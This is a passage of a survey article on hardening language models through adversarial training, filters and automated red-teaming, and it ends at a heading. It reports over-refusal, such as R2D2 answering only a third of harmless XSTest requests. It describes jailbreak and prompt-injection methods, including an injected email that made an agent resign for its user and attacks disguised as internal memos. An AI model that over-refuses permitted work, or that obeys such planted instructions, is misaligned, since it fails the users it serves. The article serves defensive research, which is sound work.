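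Part of R2D2's improvement also came from refusing too much. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, gave the model 40 harmless commands, such as requests for a story or a chocolate cake recipe, and it complied with only 42.5% of them. HarmBench phrases its harmful requests as commands, and the model had evidently learned to refuse that phrasing. It refused a command to tell a story but complied when asked "Could you please". The same polite phrasing got it to answer a dangerous request it had refused as a command.

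Standard benchmark scores mostly didn't show this. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it scored slightly higher than Zephyr. But researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template used in real conversations. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while Zephyr refused none.

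### Perturbing vectors instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search over tokens by perturbing the vectors that represent them, called embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses almost the same inner step as Mądry and colleagues used for images. It nudges every embedding in the prompt in the direction that makes a harmful reply more likely:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(t \mid x+\delta)\bigr)$$

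Here δ is the total change to the embeddings, α is the step size, and a fixed limit keeps δ small. After ten such steps, the defender trains the model on the perturbed prompt with roughly the same three-part loss as R2D2. The perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any words, so no user could type them.

Xhonneux and colleagues count 234,000 passes through the model for a full CAT run and 166 million for R2D2. They took R2D2's settings from its code, which specifies 2,000 training steps. With the 500 steps that Mazeika and colleagues report, R2D2 would need about a quarter as many passes, still far more than CAT.

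A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how far training has shifted the defender towards the refusal and away from the harmful reply, compared with the original model. If *h* is that shift, the loss is

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where β is a constant. The loss is lowest at one particular shift and rises again beyond it, so the defender gains nothing by becoming ever more certain to refuse.

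The next table shows some results before and after training. The attack columns give the share of 40 HarmBench requests on which the attack succeeded, and the "harmless" column gives the share of the 40 harmless commands that the model obeyed.

| Model and method | GCG | PAIR | Harmless | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 38.9 → 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 54.3 → 50.7 |
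| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 69.4 → 67.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% | 69.4 → 67.2 |

Training on perturbed vectors that don't correspond to any text protected the models against the text attacks GCG generates, while fine-tuning without the perturbations did not. Against PAIR, the results ranged from no improvement to complete resistance. The test used only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences are weak evidence.

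Theorists have since tried to explain why this carries over to text. Fu and Wang explain it through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and use their explanation to derive an extra term for the loss. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites a theoretical result that training on short suffixes like GCG's can protect against much longer ones, whose length grows as the square of the training length. Neither result implies protection against a persuasive paraphrase.

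### Perturbing deeper layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, argue that fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful capabilities without removing them. They therefore train the model against attacks on its internal activations, which represent more abstract features than single words. Each attack adjusts the prompt's activations at four layers to make a harmful reply more likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

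Llama 3 8B was tested after ordinary refusal training and after refusal training that also perturbed its embeddings and activations. The attack rows give the share of attacks that succeeded. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's reply.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
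| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Ordinary refusal training seems to have made PAIR attacks more effective, whereas training with perturbations made them less effective. Training with perturbations took nine times as much compute as refusal training, but a similar run on Llama 2 used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the hardened Llama 3 by hand.

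A later test suggests that the 99.8% in the last row is too high. *MixAT* (2025) took a published version of Llama 3 that had undergone latent adversarial training and tested it on XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model answered 63.6% of the requests, compared with 98% for the original Llama 3.

### Combining words and vectors

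*MixAT* combines paraphrases with embedding perturbations, because small perturbations around a plain harmful request may never reach the region where a good paraphrase lies. A model first rewrites the request using one of several persuasion techniques, an attack known as PAP, and the method then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten request. Another version of the method trains on paraphrases and perturbations separately.

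The table compares the methods on Zephyr 7B, except R2D2, which is a separate model from the same base. The attack columns give the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. The last column gives the share on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, counting the plain request as one of the seven.

| Training | XSTest answered | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
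| None | 98.8% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 50.8% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| Paraphrases only | 94% | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Both, separately | 47.2% | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 74% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG | 56.4% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on paraphrases alone protects well against other fluent attacks but poorly against GCG, while R2D2 is weakest against PAP. Training on both kinds of attack closes most of the gap. Adding GCG attacks brings a further gain (last row) but made training eight times as expensive.

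The scores also show how unreliable a single robustness figure can be. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on 7.5% of requests here, but on 48% in Mazeika and colleagues' test. Xhonneux and colleagues report a success rate of 40% in their text and 60% in their table. Differences in the use of the chat template may explain part of the variation, since R2D2 refuses much more often with the template than without it.

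Over-refusal remains the main drawback. All the models in the table scored within about 1.5 points of one another on MMLU, but the share of XSTest requests they answered ranged from a third to nearly all, so MMLU alone would not reveal the problem. On Llama 3 8B, MixAT reduced that share from 98% to 40%, a much larger drop than on Zephyr.

### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) changes how a model represents harmful content internally, without searching for attacks during training. Training makes the model's activations on harmful text as unlike the original model's as possible, while keeping them close to the original's on ordinary conversations and existing refusals. If an attack later gets the model to begin a harmful reply, its activations should move away from those that would let it continue sensibly.

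This could make the exact wording of an attack less important, because many different prompts lead to the same harmful content. The training data still influence which harmful inputs trigger the change, so a red-teaming loop could help by finding gaps in that data. The paper also reports that leaving out the part that preserves existing refusals made the model more robust but less capable.

Within weeks, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, achieved a 100% attack success rate after a few simple changes to an attack on the embeddings. His attack could change the embeddings without limit, which someone using a chat website can't do. The result contradicted the original claim of robustness to such attacks, but it doesn't show that text attacks would work equally well. Xhonneux, Schwinn and colleagues found that unlimited changes to the embeddings also broke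 all their own hardened models.

### Reinforcement learning and a faulty reward

An AI agent should ignore a planted instruction and still finish the user's task, so training it to refuse is often wrong. The task may take dozens of steps, and writing an ideal run for every attack would be laborious. With reinforcement learning, the developer only has to score what the defender model does. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, rewarding the defenders for both resisting the attack and completing the task.

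In one common form of reinforcement learning, the defender writes several replies to the same prompt, and training compares each reply's reward *r* with the average for the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Training makes replies with a positive *A* more probable and the rest less probable, so the method depends heavily on the reward. If a reward model scores a refusal 0.4 and a persuasive but harmful reply 0.9, their *A* values are −0.25 and +0.25, and training makes the harmful reply more likely.

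Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, look for failures in both the main model and the reward model, and repair the reward model before they train the main model. An attacker model builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes one harmful and one safe reply. The researchers then check whether the main model complies with the prompt and whether the reward model mistakes harmful text for a good answer. If only the main model fails, they add the prompt to its training data. If only the reward model fails, they add the pair of replies to the reward model's data. If both fail, they add the case to both sets. These cases are the most serious, because ordinary training would reinforce the harmful behaviour.

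The attacker favours components that have worked before and others from the same category. It produced 4,000 examples in nine hours on eight A100 processors. Repairing the reward model took another two and a half hours, and training the main model, Qwen3-1.7B, took one and a half.

The next table compares ARES with the same two-stage training on a general safety dataset of 10,800 examples. Both started from a version of Qwen that Liang and colleagues had trained only to be helpful.

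| Test | Starting model | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies on StrongREJECT's requests | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| MMLU | 48% | 61% | 56% |

Training on the attacks found on this model was more useful than training on a larger set of general examples, with only slightly more over-refusal. The MMLU scores are harder to interpret. Helpfulness training had reduced Qwen's score from 57% to 48%. ARES brought it almost back to 57%, and the general data raised it above 57%.

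Repairing the reward model probably accounts for part of the gain. With 3,000 ARES prompts and the original reward model, the main model gave safe replies to 86% of HarmBench requests. When the reward model was repaired too, the main model reached 91% with only 2,000 examples.

When Liang and colleagues repeated the search on the repaired model, the share of attacks that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. This resembles a test on the training distribution, because the new attacks came from the same kind of search over the same components. The researchers describe the remaining failures as mostly complex or ambiguous, and argue that removing them would increase over-refusal. ARES covers only single messages, and the researchers didn't design it to resist suffix attacks such as GCG.

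### Choosing what to train on

Attacks that work some of the time are the most useful for reinforcement learning. If an attack always or never works, all the replies may get the same reward, in which case every *A* in the reward formula is zero and the defender learns nothing from the attack. When an attack always works, the developer can first fine-tune the defender on a good answer, perhaps one obtained with a safety instruction, as in MART. The developer can move attacks that have stopped working to the regression test.

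R2D2 shows that the variety of the attacks used in training matters at least as much as their success. Rainbow Teaming's grid or WildTeaming's tactics can supply this variety before training begins. The target replies also need variety. CAT trains every model towards the same short apology, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed the safety losses too far. They therefore set cut-offs beyond which these losses have almost no effect.

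Developers usually train on much more ordinary data than attack data. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one, and R2D2's code has the same ratio. Meta used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data for Llama 2-Chat. Ge and colleagues added no helpfulness data to balance the safety data in MART. They relied on the helpfulness threshold instead, and helpfulness declined slightly.

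The kind of ordinary data matters too. ARES mixes its attacks with general conversations and with harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The researchers removed each in turn:

| Training data | Safe replies on StrongREJECT | XSTest refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 97% | 10% | 56% |
| Without general conversations | 96% | 14% | 51% |
| Without easily refused requests | 99% | 19% | 54% |

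General conversations mainly preserved the model's knowledge, while harmless requests that look dangerous nearly halved its over-refusal but lowered its safety by two points. This may explain why R2D2 and CAT refused so many harmless requests despite the seven-to-one ratio. Their ordinary data came from general conversations, which contain few harmless requests that look dangerous, so training rarely corrected the models for refusing them.

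Repeated training can also undo earlier repairs. MART's defender trains on new prompts in each round and may stop resisting old ones. Its unsafe rate on both fixed test sets kept falling over four rounds, so there was no sign of overall forgetting, though individual repairs could still have been lost. The usual precaution is to mix some earlier attacks into each new round. R2D2 does something similar by updating old attacks from its pool and reusing them.

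Another precaution is to penalise changes from the original model's predictions, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for Llama 3. They applied the penalty only to ordinary conversations. On attacks, it would pull the model back towards the replies that training is meant to remove. A developer can also retrain the original model on all the attacks collected so far, which avoids favouring the latest ones but takes more compute with every round.

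### Training a filter instead

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and train a separate classifier to block attacks or harmful replies. A new filter can't damage the main model's knowledge or undo its earlier training, and it's much smaller, so the developer can update it quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes updating the filter after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. A language model writes many variants of each example, and the filter trains on those so it can also catch versions nobody has reported yet.

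Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a constitution, a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. A language model uses it to generate large amounts of classifier training data, which the researchers then vary further. They also add many harmless prompts and replies to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate new data.

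The system has two classifiers. One reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The other reads the user's prompt and looks for attempts to get around the output classifier, for example by asking for the answer in code. The researchers tested the system through thousands of hours of red-teaming, mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many harmful questions.

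An output classifier that is given only the reply can miss harmful content whose meaning depends on the prompt. For example, a list of cooking steps may look harmless without the prompt in which the user defined each ingredient as something else. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore introduces a classifier that evaluates the reply together with the whole conversation.

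They also reduced computation by having a low-compute classifier check all the traffic and send only suspicious conversations to one that needs more compute. If the first check takes 1 unit of compute and the second takes 100, and 2% of conversations need both, the average is 3 units per conversation instead of 100. The system includes linear probes, which are very small classifiers that read the main model's activations and so add little computation. The circuit-breakers paper had discussed a similar alternative to its own method, in which a monitor checks the activations for signs of harm and stops the reply.

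The finished system used 40 times less compute than Perez and Sharma's basic version of the conversation classifier and refused 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. An attack that worked on only seven of the questions, or got less detailed answers to all eight, didn't count as a success, so this result isn't comparable with the attack success rates above.

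Filters of this kind suit topics where the harmful content itself is recognisable. They are less suited to indirect prompt injections, because the filter would have to work out who gave the instruction, which is the same problem the main model has.

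## Where the loop runs in development and after release

A developer can attack a model from the first usable checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) until withdrawing the product. The attacks may stay much the same, but the possible repairs change. During training, the developer can turn a successful attack into a training example. Shortly before release, the developer can respond by delaying the launch or adding a safeguard. After release, the quickest repair is often a new filter or a changed setting, since a new checkpoint takes longer to train and test.

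### During training

During development, Google turns its content policies into automated tests and runs them on successive versions of Gemini, according to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). People and other models also probe Gemini for weaknesses, and this probing supplies prompts for fine-tuning. If Gemini breaks a policy, or refuses when an acceptable answer exists, Google creates a better reply for it to learn from.

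Developers can also use failures to change the reward in reinforcement learning. Part of that reward comes from a critic, a model instructed to grade replies by written rules. Developers can rewrite these rules without collecting new human ratings, so this is one of the faster repairs during training.

For automated red-teaming, Google prompts groups of Gemini models to attack the Gemini version under test. The attackers send ordinary text and can't see the tested model's internals. Several judges score the replies, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts. The starting material includes policy guidelines, trending topics and past problems. Gemini also drafts guidelines, which people review before use.

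Google says the system produces thousands of useful examples an hour for each area it tests and has found new problems before release. The attackers look for unhelpful replies as well as dangerous ones, so over-refusal counts as a failure. The table gives the violation rates they found.

| Violation | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 43.5% | 24.3% |
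| Unhelpful replies | 9.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Dangerous and unhelpful replies both became less common between Gemini 1.5 and 2.5. But from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash, dangerous replies became slightly more common while unhelpful ones became rarer. Google had found that the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests, and it deliberately made their successors refuse less often. These rates come from a search for failures, so ordinary users would see such replies far less often.

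People still check some of the results. A few of Google's standard automated tests flagged more policy violations from Gemini 2.5 Flash than from 1.5 Flash. Staff read the flagged replies and concluded that the increase was overwhelmingly due to false positives or minor violations, mostly in creative writing. Without that check, Google might have trained the model to refuse harmless fiction.

### The email attacks on Gemini

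Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind run a separate set of attacks for indirect prompt injection. They continuously attack past, current and future versions of Gemini, so they can compare each new version with older ones. In the main scenario, Gemini summarizes emails that include a planted message with instructions to send the attacker private information from the user's conversation.

Google automated the writing of these messages in several ways, and *Gemini 2.5* gives results for three of them:

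- Actor-critic uses an attacker model to suggest a text. The defender returns a probability that the attack will succeed, and the attacker model revises the text to raise it.
- Beam search begins with a blunt request to send the information. It adds random tokens to the end, keeps them if the probability of success rises, and removes them otherwise.
- TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) has an attacker model try out natural-language scenarios such as role-play. It sees only the defender's replies, without any probabilities, so it is closest to what an outsider could do.

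Shi and colleagues used a fourth generator, linear generation, to generate training attacks. A test attack should be a single text that works in as many conversations as possible, but training needs many different texts, so the strongest search isn't necessarily the best source of training data. The researchers prepared 2,000 synthetic prompts for each scenario.

Against Gemini 2.0 without added defences, they could reach an attack success rate above 70% in every setting they tried. The next table shows how the three test attacks fared against successive models when the private information was a passport number. Each figure is the share of 500 held-out conversations in which the best text from that attack extracted the number. (Google prints the newer models' rates and the changes from the 1.5 models, and the 1.5 figures follow from these.)

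| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted two of the attacks better than its predecessor, but TAP almost always succeeded against it. Google thinks TAP succeeded because the newer model was more capable and therefore responded better to creative instructions, including an attacker's. The smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite resisted TAP better, at 64.8%, which Google attributes to lower capability rather than real resilience.

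Google first added adversarial training against indirect injections with Gemini 2.5, and credits it for the lower rates. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes training Gemini on realistic scenarios with planted instructions, which the automated attacks generated. Gemini learned to ignore those instructions and carry out the user's original request. Google DeepMind reports that the training did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks.

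The table can't isolate the effect of this training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways. Google's explanation is plausible, though, because TAP had become more effective as Gemini became more capable. Gemini 2.5 was more capable still, so without adversarial training one might have expected TAP to work at least as well on it as before.

A real attacker would choose the method that works best, and that method still succeeded 53.6% of the time against 2.5 Flash and 63.8% against 2.5 Pro. Testing 2.5 Flash with beam search alone would have given a very misleading success rate of 4.2%. Google describes Pro as less resilient than Flash, which is true for two of the attacks but not for TAP.

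Google DeepMind also tried defences that don't change the model's weights. Some change the prompt by including examples of injections and correct responses, rephrasing the retrieved text, or telling the model to treat that text as less authoritative than the user (a version of this is called spotlighting). Others check the model's input or output. A classifier can screen for injected instructions, a perplexity filter can reject improbable strings, and in self-reflection the model reviews its own behaviour.

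These defences greatly reduced the success of prewritten attacks. When the search ran again with the defence in place, spotlighting and self-reflection became much less effective. Google DeepMind concluded that testing with static attacks alone creates a false sense of security. Adding a filter is therefore a reason to repeat the search, because the old attacks were optimised against a different system.

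### The release decision

The people who train a model have seen many of its test prompts and may have trained on them, deliberately or not. Google therefore has a separate team run what it calls assurance evaluations before release. The developers receive the main findings but never the individual prompts, because the next model could otherwise pass by learning those cases.

The results go to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council, which reviews releases, and to the teams that build products with the model, which can add filters. Experts set the launch thresholds for child safety in advance. In the evaluations for Gemini 2.5, the violation rate was low overall but relatively high for questions about images. With this result, developers can direct their own attackers at images and look for the cause, but they have to find their own examples.

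Google also updates the prompts as risks change, which keeps the test relevant but makes it hard to compare results across model families. The email attacks, by contrast, test old and new model versions in the same scenario. Developers need a fixed test to track trends, along with a changing one that can catch new problems.

The public usually sees less than the council does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the model card for a later model, lists how that model's automated safety scores differ from an earlier model's. It states that the scores don't come from human evaluation or red-teaming, so readers can't use them to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

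Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. It doesn't specify how often providers must test or require them to train their models on the attacks they find.

### Retraining a model already in use

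ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. Its agent mode can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, often on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company keeps searching for attacks on this agent after release.

OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, as it later did with GPT-Red. Both models can test and revise drafts before submitting an attack. A simulator runs the agent as if it had come across the planted text during its task, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

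OpenAI's automated attacker has access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, so it gets more information from each failed attempt than an outside attacker would. For example, the reasoning can show whether the agent missed the planted text or recognized and ignored it, which affects how the attack should be revised.

In one attack, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, took the instructions as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf instead. According to OpenAI, other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that neither its human red-teamers nor outside reports had found.

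In December 2025, OpenAI announced an update prompted by a new class of such attacks. The company trained new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, focusing on attacks that worked at the time, and then released the resulting checkpoint to all Atlas users. Records of successful attacks also led to changes outside the model. They can show, for example, gaps in monitoring or safety instructions in the agent's prompt that need rewording.

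OpenAI can feed real attacks into the same process. If it sees an outside attacker using a new technique, it can have its attacker model imitate the technique and train the agent on the results. This adds techniques to the loop that the attacker model might not have found on its own.

OpenAI gave no attack success rates for the old or the new checkpoint. Its account shows that an automated search can lead to a fix for a released product, but outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was or how long it lasted. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

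Meta's MART, by contrast, was a research loop that ran in fixed rounds and ended when its attacker stopped finding enough new failures. A company that sells access to a model can keep the loop going and replace the model for everyone at once. One that publishes its weights, as Meta did with Llama, can also release a hardened version, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

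### Repairs outside the model

Gemini can read email and documents in Workspace, Google's office software, so an attacker can put instructions in front of it by emailing a user. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a catalogue of attacks on Workspace drawn from human red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, and attacks that have appeared in public. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it duplicates an old one, record its technique and likely effect, and assign it to a team.

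A program then generates variants of the attack, which Google divides into training and validation sets. What happens next depends on the repair:

| Defence | How Google updates it |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as requiring the user's confirmation or restricting links | Change a central configuration |
| Classifiers | Retrain them on the variants |
| Language models that act as safeguards | Rewrite their instructions |
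| Gemini itself | Train it to ignore the injected instructions |

The fixed rules are the quickest to change. If a new attack always contains a certain kind of text, Google can block that text before retraining anything. An attacker may soon find another wording, but a rule that limits what the agent can do, such as requiring confirmation before it sends a message, doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

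Google measures the effect of a new defence by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace programs with the defence on and then off. Everything else stays the same, so any difference probably comes from the defence. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between two generations of Gemini, but it doesn't show that the defence covers new attacks. The validation set consists of variants of attacks in the catalogue, so the test is close to the easiest kind, where training and test attacks come from the same source.

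Many variants can also give a false impression of coverage. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

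The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. PISmith's collection was larger but gave the weaker defence. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the model trained on it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because simple attacks had already beaten the original model on all 40 tasks. The sample is small, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups tested.

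They attribute this to attack tools reusing a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task. Both tools are designed to enforce variety, but they measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. Google's catalogue also records techniques, so the number of different techniques in it is probably a better guide to coverage than the number of variants.

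Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar loop for Chrome's agent. Security researchers write a varied set of attacks, language models expand it, and an automated system builds malicious websites around the results in an isolated environment. The tests prioritize attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements or social media comments, or do lasting harm, such as unwanted payments or stolen passwords. Chrome's engineers see the attack success rate after each change, so they can tell if a new feature reopens an old weakness. Chrome's automatic updates then deliver the fix.

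Much of Chrome's protection is meant to work even when an injection fools the main model. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks every action the agent proposes and can veto those that don't serve the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Other checks limit which sites the agent can read or write to, and the agent is supposed to ask permission before making a purchase or sending a message.

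These layers make an attack success rate harder to interpret. Suppose a web page persuades the agent to buy a watch, but the user declines to confirm the purchase. This is a failed attack in a test of the whole product but a successful one in a test of the model alone. If the company later drops the confirmation step for small purchases, the old weakness becomes dangerous even though the model hasn't changed. A developer therefore needs to record both results and repeat the tests whenever the product or the model changes.

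Google appears to do this for its newer agents. *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* explains that Google's red teams attacked the complete system before launch. They hid prompt injections in documents, emails and web pages to see whether Gemini would leak private data, bypass a confirmation request or misuse the isolated computer where it runs code. Google turned their findings into automated tests, which run continuously as models and tools change.

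A test of a filter also has to measure how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes. PromptGuard, a tool that detects prompt injections, discards any email or document it flags, including any information the agent needed from it. In one test reported by Help Net Security, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE's training did, so it would rank as the better defence on attack success rate alone, but the agent finished only 16% of the users' tasks.

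Filters for jailbreaks, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, also need training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers built a jailbreak dataset for probes that read Gemini's activations. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of harmful requests and had it work each one into a story. The rewriting could make a request harmless, so another model checked whether the reply was harmful.

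The researchers first used a more complicated method based on PAIR, which revised each prompt repeatedly. They dropped it because it was not significantly better than a single rewrite. For GPT-Red, by contrast, repeated queries made a large difference. The value of an adaptive search seems to depend on the target and the kind of attack, so it makes sense to compare it with a simple rewrite before running it at every update.

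### Testing a model that someone else trained

Most companies that build products on a language model rent it from a developer. They can't change its weights, or can do so only within the limits of a fine-tuning service, but they can attack their own product each time something in it changes. Three open-source tools are in common use for this:

- garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, works like a scanner that checks a computer for known vulnerabilities. Its probes send prepared attacks, and its detectors check the replies for signs of success.
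- PyRIT, from Microsoft, is a toolkit for building attacks. A tester sets a goal and combines converters, which translate, encode or otherwise alter a prompt, with scorers, which judge the replies. An attacker model can also pursue the goal over several turns.
- promptfoo starts from a description of the application and the risks to test. It generates suitable attacks, grades the replies and can run automatically whenever a programmer changes the application.

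These tools cover the search and the scoring but not the training. A company would normally save the results for its current version, run the same tests on the proposed one, and investigate anything that got worse. It should do this after a model update and after a change to the system prompt, a tool or a data source, because a new tool can allow an injection that used to produce only a rude summary to delete files.

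AVID (2026), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports a single garak result for gemma-3n-E4B-it, a small open model from Google. The probe planted instructions in text the model had to process, and a detector searched the replies for certain trigger words. The model passed 124 of 168 tests (73.8%), an attack success rate of 26.2% per attempt.

If the tests are independent, chance alone could move that score by about seven percentage points either way. A new version that passed 78% might be no better than the old one. The result also covers only one kind of injection and one bare model. A company that builds a shop's email assistant on the model would still have to test that assistant with its actual instructions and tools.

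Suppose the assistant can issue refunds, and a test shows that a line hidden in a customer's email can trigger one. The company could have ordinary code check that the order exists, require staff to approve refunds above a certain sum, or remove the refund tool. It could also reword the system prompt, add a filter, stay on the older model or switch to another supplier. None of these repairs makes the model itself less likely to follow a planted instruction. To change that, the company has to report the attack to the model's developer and wait for a fix.

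Limiting what the tool can do is usually a more dependable fix than changing the system prompt. A check on the order number works however persuasive the email is, whereas a new sentence in the prompt may stop only the wording used in the test. Model developers can also download the same open-source tools and train on their prompts, so a good score against prepared attacks may show little beyond the model having seen them before.

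Newer tools have an AI agent devise the attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a platform on which a red-teaming agent attacks other agents, directly through the user's messages or indirectly through their tools and surroundings. The agent developed its attacks on GPT-5.1, and the researchers then tried them on other models. The indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4% on GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4.

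Attacks found on one model can therefore help test another, even one from a different company. But these rates are a poor basis for choosing a supplier. A new search against GPT-5.4 might have found attacks that worked better on it, so 35.9% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

The red-teaming agent also came to rely on one general approach, which was to disguise its instructions as an institution's technical documentation, compliance policies or internal memos. The attacked agents tended to defer to these. A company can use this finding, for instance, by having staff review the descriptions of outside tools before its agent reads them. To find attacks that don't rely on false authority, the company would have to reward the red-teaming agent for using other techniques or bring in people with different ideas.

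## Whether hardened models resist attacks they have not seen

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after training it on GPT-Red's prompt injections. OpenAI kept several kinds of attack out of that training to test the model on them. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these unfamiliar attacks, but its results on them were far worse than OpenAI's headline figures.

### What OpenAI kept out of training

Wallace and colleagues took a set of GPT-Red's indirect injections and ran each one several times against a defender to see how often it worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. If four attacks had worked in 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of trials, for example, they would have trained GPT-5.6 on the first two and tested it on the other two.

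Both halves came from the same attacker, so they may share techniques. The researchers therefore also held out one whole dataset from each area, such as web search or function calling. These datasets had different tasks and scenarios from the training data. The researchers also held out all agentic coding, in which an agent edits files and runs commands. GPT-Red had practised attacking coding agents, but GPT-5.6 never trained on those attacks.

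During training, GPT-5.6 came to resist more than 50% of held-out attacks on each of these tests, and 89% on the best one. It did much better on other tests. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stronger half, held-out datasets and agentic coding | 11% to just under 50% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the scenarios of the 2025 competition | below 4% |
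| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | 0% |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |

The last figure comes from the announcement that accompanied the paper. Wallace and colleagues also say there that the success rate of fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the defender's private reasoning, fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6. The paper's own figures work out at 94.8% and 4.1%.

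### Why the figures differ so much

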